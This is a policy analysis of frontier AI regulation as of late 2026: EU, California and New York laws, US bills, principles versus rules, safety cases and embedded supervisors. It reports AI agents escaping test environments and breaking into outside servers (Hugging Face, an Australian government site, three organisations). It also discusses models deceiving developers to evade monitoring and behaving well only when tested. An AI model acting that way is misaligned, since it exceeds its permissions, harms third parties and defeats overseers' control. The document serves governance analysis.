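Employees are another source of information, as the US Food and Drug Administration found when it investigated cigarette companies. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely an AI company's staff can talk to outside experts. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, and a week later the three published an open letter denying they had mishandled sensitive information.

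The dispute partly concerns METR. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the researchers had done.

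Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also says that the company's messages about the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urges OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

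The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, including some that could help attackers, and an employee can breach a reasonable policy while trying to improve safety. But OpenAI has not explained what the researchers shared or which policy they broke, so the remaining staff may be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. If they say less out of caution, METR will learn less, even if the dismissals were justified.

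## Frontier AI: what the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 require

The main frontier AI laws require a company to write its own safety plan, show it to the public or to officials, and follow it. They are therefore mostly management-based, with some detailed rules on deadlines and reporting. They differ most in what happens when a company's plan is weak.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who judges whether the safety measures are adequate |
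|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | The EU AI Office, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody in government |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody in government |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the US House | Private organisations licensed by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the US Senate on 3 December | The regulator, before release, with help from private organisations |
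| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

The three laws identify the models they cover mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough to be covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds are detailed rules that an official can apply without knowing whether a model is dangerous.

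### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes four duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the most advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice fills in much of the detail.

| Duty in the Act | Type of rule | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art" | Detailed about testing, but open about the method | Outside evaluators in most cases |
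| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Management-based | A written safety framework and a report on each model |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Detailed, but with an open deadline | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | General principle | A stated security goal that covers at least insiders and attackers other than states |

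Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, also co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models.

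The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code works much like the industry standards for small aircraft, which manufacturers can follow or replace with their own method.

To meet the duty to assess and mitigate risks, every signatory to the Code must consider whether its model could help people attack computer systems. Its framework must define risk tiers by what the model can do and explain why the company considers the risk below a certain tier acceptable. The company might, for example, require extra safeguards once a model breaks into a well-defended network in more than 10 percent of attempts.

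Suppose the company runs 20 tests and the model succeeds once. Its measured success rate is 5 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could be as high as about 22 percent. The Code requires a safety margin for this sort of uncertainty. The company then writes up the tests, the margin and its decision in a report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model is released.

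The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. An official with a checklist could confirm that it contains a tier, test results and a margin, but it takes someone who understands both hacking and AI to judge whether 10 percent is a sensible limit or whether the tests were hard enough. The law firm Kennedys notes that the framework is supposed to ensure that risks are "acceptable". The company proposes what counts as acceptable, and the AI Office can disagree.

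If the AI Office finds the measures inadequate, the Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

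### The EU inquiries into escaped agents

The Commission began using these powers within three months. In October 2026 its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

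The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies. Formal investigations could begin this month.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, citing an exemption for research. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company could therefore argue that the Act did not yet cover an unreleased model when it escaped from a test.

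There are several replies to this argument. Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model can count as on the market once its developer puts it into service within its own system. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. Companies that signed the Code also agreed that their safety frameworks would cover models still in development.

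None of these replies settles the matter, because the Commission's guidance does not bind the courts, a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and "development" could refer only to further work on models already on sale. The exemption looks strongest for a model that has never left the laboratory and weakest for a new version of a released product. To decide which description fits, the Commission needs to know exactly which model was running and what it was for, and it has to get most of that information from the companies.

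If the exemption does apply, the AI Office will have little power over accidents during testing until a company releases the model. More expertise would not help then, because the law itself would limit what the Office could do.

### California: a plan that nobody has to approve

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

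The framework must include a description of the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Anyone can read the framework on the company's website. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. The law does not require the office to approve the framework or judge the thresholds.

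The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a framework, breaks it or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Proving a violation requires skill in investigation more than in AI. To show that a company skipped a test it had promised, a lawyer needs the company's records but does not have to judge the quality of the test.

A weak promise is therefore safer for a company than a strong one. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a known virus, and another promises to withhold only models that could design a new virus. Both have complied with the law, but if each then releases a model that helps amateurs make known viruses, only the first has broken its framework. Public pressure may partly correct this, because researchers and customers can compare the published frameworks.

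The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into a government website without hurting anybody, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would not meet that part of the definition. A separate part covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

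SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. The protection does not cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, which were the subject of the dispute at OpenAI.

### New York: from a safety standard to a reporting law

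The New York legislature passed a more demanding bill in June 2025. It would have forbidden a company to release a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Because this was a general principle, a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, probably after hearing experts from both sides.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version drops the ban and largely follows California's law, requiring companies to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. It replaces a principle that somebody would have to interpret with a management-based rule that an official can mostly enforce by comparing a company's conduct with its own documents.

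The reporting duty is stricter than California's. Suppose engineers discover that a model has been deceiving them outside any test to avoid monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company has 72 hours to report this to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe what happened.

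The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if the company reports late or lies. But if the company reports promptly and then responds badly, the office has no general power to order a better response or stop the company from using the model. The office can write regulations and will publish annual reports, so it may develop some expertise, though at first it will mostly rely on what companies tell it.

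### The FRONTIER Act: the government checks the checkers

The three proposals in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

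The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would prevent states from adding certain obligations of their own, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

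Both versions rely on private "independent verification organisations" to examine companies. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires a developer to hire one if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It reports to the company and the government at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures are good enough.

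The July bill sets a general principle that a company's precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $2 billion a year, and one expert puts the annual chance of a $500 billion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the model passes. If another expert puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model fails. In the 1980s, the NRC's estimates of reactor accidents were about as uncertain.

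This test is in one respect more lenient than the British nuclear test. If a $1 million safeguard would halve the first expert's estimate of the risk, British law would require the company to install it, but the July bill would not, because the benefits outweigh the risk even without the safeguard.

The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the verifiers who test models, though it would not have to test models itself. Before licensing a verifier, it must find every element of the verifier's plan adequate, including the tests and how the verifier will keep them up to date. It must revoke the licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on these decisions.

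Verifiers who are both skilled and independent may be hard to find, since so many experts work for AI companies. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected this, because the duty to hire a verifier begins only after the government has licensed one that can take clients. The company also chooses and pays its verifier, which raises the same doubts as outside audits of chemical plants. The July text requires rules on conflicts of interest but leaves the regulator to write them.

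The regulator would also have to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new risk assessment. The July bill gives it 180 days to write all these rules. By comparison, the Atomic Energy Commission took nearly two years to hold its hearings and finish a single rule on emergency cooling.

The July bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. The government would then need its own experts, or a verifier's evidence, to answer the company's engineers.

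### The MONITOR Act: permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a company would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

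The FRONTIER Act lets a company release its model unless the government intervenes, while the MONITOR Act makes the company wait for approval. Under the MONITOR Act, a shortage of experts would therefore delay releases instead of letting unexamined models through. That would give companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but also a reason to press an understaffed one for quick approvals, as American utilities did in the late 1960s.

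Private verifiers would supply much of the testing expertise here too. But the regulator would have to decide every application, so it would need people who could tell when a verifier's tests had missed something. It would also have to settle what evidence is enough for approval. Without a published standard, it would judge models one at a time, much as the Atomic Energy Commission judged its first reactors.

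### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a law with compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts.

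Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. They would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that they would run tests as well as observe. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

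This proposal would require the most expertise from the government. Placing five evaluators at each of six companies would take 30 people, which could be most of CAISI's present staff, and writing standards and reviewing results would take more. The government would need to hire many more specialists or borrow them from other agencies.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs used to develop them. A cap on one such input, computing power, would be a detailed rule that officials could check using records of chip use. A cap on capability growth would be performance-based, and CAISI would first need a reliable measure of capability. A changing mix of tasks could distort that measure, as with OpenAI's figures for its own agents.

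CAISI could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. To apply the requirement, somebody would have to decide how much a person must understand about an AI agent's work before their approval counts as meaningful oversight.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. For more than a year, the Secretary might therefore have to decide without the new evaluators and safety standards whether a model was too dangerous to run.

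## Should frontier AI start with principles or rules?

Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments start by regulating frontier AI mostly through general principles and move towards detailed rules as good practice emerges. A law might require a developer to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level and let the developer decide how.

The proposal also calls for regulators and independent evaluators to watch closely how companies apply the principles, with powers to obtain information and correct bad practice. Governments would urgently hire the experts needed for this work. Without both measures, companies would be judging themselves, which is close to what happens under California's SB 53.

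### Choosing how specific to be

Schuett and colleagues choose the level of detail for each requirement separately, rather than for a whole law. They ask how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. The answers set an upper limit on how specific the requirement should be. They then ask whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should write the details, which depends on who has the expertise and who can update the text quickly.

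They apply this method to nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023. One is the capability scaling policy, in which a company names the dangerous abilities that would call for extra safeguards. The company promises to test for those abilities and to pause development if it cannot put the safeguards in place. Schuett and colleagues would keep this requirement general because experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate and the companies hold most of the relevant information. The law could require a policy and describe its purpose without setting the thresholds.

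They would make the duty to report information much more specific. Officials already know roughly what to ask for, and many companies publish standard summaries of their models. Companies also have a reason to withhold information, to protect trade secrets. A regulator could write these requirements itself rather than leave them to a standards body, where the industry might have more influence.

The laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow this pattern. New York will require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours but let them set their own risk thresholds.

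### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their proposal and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong.

| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 | Case for principles |
|---|---|---|
| Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Models beat AISI's hardest cyber range much sooner than its experts expected | Stronger |
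| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Major developers have safety frameworks and the EU has a detailed code, but tests still go out of date quickly | Slightly weaker |
| Companies are best placed to invent safety practices | They have the models and many of the researchers, though Anthropic needed government help with its nuclear classifier | Little changed |
| Companies' interests differ from the public's | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened | Unclear |
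| Regulators lack expertise and information | AISI has gained expertise, but governments still get most of their information from companies | Weaker on expertise, unchanged on information |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | There is little direct evidence | Doubtful |
| Companies can cope with legal uncertainty | They have the money, but American policy changed repeatedly in June 2026 | Slightly weaker |

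The fourth assumption supports close oversight, but as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't favor either principles or detailed rules. A company that puts profit first may interpret a principle too generously or look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

The seventh assumption rests on the wealth of the few companies involved, but wealth does not help a company know when it can release a model. Lawfare reports that the White House set up a voluntary system in early June for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Anthropic's Mythos model worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. No settled law based on either rules or principles was in place, so these reversals are weak evidence against principles. But a broad principle would also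 give officials a lot of room to change their minds.

### The nuclear precedent

Schuett and colleagues use American nuclear power as an example of the opposite approach. They say its regulation started with "concrete rules developed by in-house experts" and later moved towards principles. They add that the comparison with AI is imperfect because the US military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially had more relevant expertise than the industry.

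According to the official history, however, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged reactors individually under a general principle for years before it wrote its detailed rule on emergency cooling. Calling the government's nuclear expertise "in-house" is also misleading, because most of its experts worked for contractors.

The AEC set specific early limits on radiation exposure, a hazard that experts understood, and relied on judgement for reactor accidents. This approach fits Schuett and colleagues' method well.

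The corrected history supports their proposal in one way, because American nuclear power followed the sequence they recommend. But it also suggests that they put too much weight on expertise. The AEC had access to far more expertise than any AI regulator has, yet it began with a principle because the technology was new and the designs varied. An AI regulator with plenty of experts might sensibly do the same.

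This precedent is not reassuring, though. While the AEC relied on judgement, its commissioners approved a reactor near Detroit despite their advisers' doubts. The AEC also had no plan to replace principles with rules as its knowledge grew. It made that change after a worsening backlog and an alarming test result, when it had already issued construction permits for dozens of large reactors.

A late rule is less of a problem for AI in one respect, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers much more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a reactor. But it cannot withdraw a model that other people have downloaded. A government that starts with principles could set a date for reviewing each principle, so the move to rules doesn't have to wait for a crisis.

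### Is it easier to judge a safety plan than to write a rule?

The sixth assumption matters most because if officials cannot tell a good safety policy from a bad one, the proposal fails even if the other six are right. Schuett and colleagues think judging a practice is "significantly easier" than specifying one, and say regulators who lack the skill can ask outside experts for help.

An engineer can often see that an alarm would sound too late without being able to design the plant. A regulator can also compare several companies' policies and ask the company with the weakest one why it does less than the others.

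It is much harder to notice what a plan leaves out than to check what it includes. Both the American meat-plant inspections and the FAA's review of the 737 MAX were weak at noticing omissions.

Schuett and colleagues give another reason for doubt when they discuss tests for dangerous abilities. Testers have to find out the most a model can do by giving it better instructions, tools or extra training. The best methods differ between models, so they argue that the developer's staff are uniquely well placed to do this. But a regulator will then struggle to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the staff tested it poorly.

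Suppose a company reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at a dangerous task. With the tools the company used, the true success rate is probably below 6 percent. If a better tool would raise it to 30 percent, the regulator couldn't learn that from the report. It would have to run its own tests, which takes much the same expertise as writing a detailed rule about testing.

### When safety cases are better than rules

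Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, consider a more structured way of showing that a company has met a principle. The paper shares three authors with *From Principles to Rules*, so the two are not independent support for the same idea. It lists six conditions under which safety cases are preferable to detailed rules:

- Experts are unsure which precautions would work.
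- Rules are slow to change.
- Companies know much more than the regulator.
- The activity is very risky.
- The requirement covers only a few companies.
- Those companies can afford the extra cost.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases, although they note that experts disagree about how large the risks are. They leave the regulator's capacity off the list because it does not clearly favour either approach. Rules seem to take more capacity to write than principles do, but less to enforce.

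The choice also depends on how many models are released. In the invented example of regulatory costs, a detailed rule saved an expert regulator time only if it covered more than 22 cases before it was rewritten. If five companies each release three major models a year, the regulator has 15 cases a year. A rule that lasts two years would cover 30 cases and take less expert time than a principle, but one that has to be rewritten every year would take more.

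Safety cases have become harder to write since 2024. Buhl and colleagues expected the first ones to rely on an "inability argument" (that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm). OpenAI has since rated two of its models "Critical" for cyber capability. For such a model, a company has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted not to misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods could support such arguments.

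Buhl and colleagues also point out that a model might behave well during a test because it is being tested. A reviewer would then need evidence about how the model works internally, which even its developers largely lacked in 2024. Buhl and colleagues accept that a company should therefore not deploy a sufficiently dangerous model until it can make an adequate case. This demanding standard requires a regulator confident enough to reject a weak argument from a company that has more experts than the regulator does.

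### Nimrod and Northern Rock

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had leaked and touched a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

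Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning it had not shown they were under control. The ministry and QinetiQ did not check the work properly. All three organisations employed people who understood aircraft, so a shortage of expertise was not the main problem.

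Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted them to be much shorter and to be renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. Buhl and colleagues cite his review to support their view that safety cases need a capable reviewer. They suggest that a regulator could also commission an outside group to argue against the company's case. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

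The British bank Northern Rock failed under the Financial Services Authority (FSA), a regulator that expected banks to follow broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, and relied heavily on their managers to control risks. Northern Rock financed long-term mortgages largely with money it had to keep reborrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not borrow enough. Savers queued to withdraw their money in September, and the government nationalised the bank the following February.

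In its own review, published in March 2008, the FSA concluded that it had supervised the bank inadequately. After assessing the bank in 2006, the FSA had not given it a programme for reducing its risks and had planned to wait three years before the next full assessment. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

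Defenders of principles reply that the FSA failed to supervise Northern Rock, so the case is weak evidence of how principles work when a regulator enforces them properly. They can also point out that the bank met the detailed rules on capital. In June 2007 the FSA gave it permission to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed, and the bank then announced a higher dividend. Its main weakness was its funding, which the capital rules did not address.

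This reply is fair, but it does not help Schuett and colleagues much. Their proposal depends on close supervision, and the FSA relaxed its supervision of a bank that seemed to be doing well. A budget cut or a change of government could also lead an AI regulator to relax its supervision. A principle would then restrain companies very little, whereas a deadline or a compulsory test would still be in the law and easy to check.

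### The case for detailed rules now

The strongest argument for starting with detailed rules is that they work even when the regulator is weak. An official with no training in AI can check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours or ran a required test. The company knows in advance what it has to do, and outsiders can see whether the regulator is treating everybody alike. Buhl and colleagues concede that third parties may find it harder to scrutinise safety cases, which can be long, technical and partly secret.

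Rules also rely less on the company's judgement. A legal minimum would remove the advantage that SB 53 gives to companies that promise little. Schuett and colleagues describe what a more rule-based law might contain, such as a list of prohibited model abilities or a limit on the computing power used in training.

However, companies can exploit detailed rules. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. AI regulators could face a similar problem if a model changed its behaviour during a test, even if nobody at the company intended it.

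Rules can also go out of date, but they can sometimes be useful before they do. If a law had required a company to pause before releasing any model that beat AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the pause as soon as AISI tested it. The range would then have been useless for comparing later models, but the rule would already have forced a decision about Astra. A crude threshold can be useful if crossing it leads to an expert review instead of a permanent ban.

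Detailed rules are a sensible starting point for incident reports, record-keeping, access for evaluators and a few thresholds that trigger a review. They are a poor way to decide which safeguards are good enough, because nobody yet knows what those rules should require. This approach is close to the one Schuett and colleagues propose, but it relies less on the regulator's judgement while the regulator is still learning.

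A rule may still depend on the government's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal to require that CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could proceed if CAISI missed the deadline. The evaluation would therefore restrain companies only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with them. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, having the government evaluate models could be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

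### Supervisors who stay with one company

Peter Wills, who studies AI regulation, argued in 2025 that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise large banks. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff, and they have wide discretion over what to investigate. Wills would let AI supervisors prohibit or delay a model's deployment, order changes to the model or reverse its release.

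Some supporters of this idea want continuous supervision by a team that stays with one company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams mostly read regular reports and met managers, and looked more closely when something worried them. An AI team might begin by checking how a company manages risk, then try to reproduce a surprising safety test result. Unlike nuclear inspectors, it would not need permanent offices at the company, because most of the evidence is digital. But it might have to examine the models on site to avoid creating copies that somebody could steal.

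Teams of this size for five AI companies would total 75 to 100 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $19 million to $25 million a year, roughly two to two and a half times CAISI's maximum budget in 2024. That cost is small for a government, but finding the people would be difficult.

Continuous supervision could reveal dangers that a check before release would miss, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, as OpenAI's did. A supervisor who already knew the company's systems would also understand an incident faster.

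Banking, however, has established measures of risk, such as estimates of how much a bank could lose on a bad day, and AI has no comparable measures. Their absence makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules, but it would also leave supervisors with less evidence when they disagreed with a company.

The main objection is regulatory capture. Supervisors may come to share the company's views or hope to work there later, and many of their decisions are confidential. After the 2008 financial crisis, Columbia professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision and found that its staff were often too deferential to banks and reluctant to speak up.

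Wills suggests rotating supervisors between companies at least every five years and having them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised. Wills also suggests having another team examine the same issue at every company, which would make unusual leniency easier to notice. The drawback of rotation is that a supervisor who has spent years learning one company's systems has to start again at another.

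Even independent supervisors may act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. A supervisor of AI companies would need both the authority to make serious findings and a deadline for acting on them.

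### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants evaluators inside AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei also called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

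The November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The plan's 90-day wait is a detailed rule that an official could check with a calendar, although someone would first have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" than the last. Officials would need far more expertise to use the power to block training, because they would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. Evaluators inside the company could provide some of the information for both decisions.

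David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The phrase can also describe companies that seek regulation to hold back competitors. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when he blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

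The objection has some force, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.4 percent of revenue from a company with $5 billion in sales, but 20 percent from one with $100 million. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies from the main duties, as California does. Supporters can also point out that the plan would slow Anthropic's own work. But the leading company may gain from a slowdown that applies to everybody, so its willingness to accept one does not establish its motive.

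Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei from the other direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after an earlier essay in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November plan partly addresses this concern by giving the government power to block training.

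Whether placing evaluators inside the companies would address Karpf's criticism depends on who employs them. If the company chooses and pays them, they will face some of the same pressures as the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA. Government employees would be more independent, but they would still need protection from capture and the authority to publish or escalate what they found. Sacks's objection is another reason to prefer government evaluators. Because they can see several companies' systems, they can rely less on Anthropic's account of which rules are necessary, and they may notice when a proposed rule would mainly burden Anthropic's competitors.
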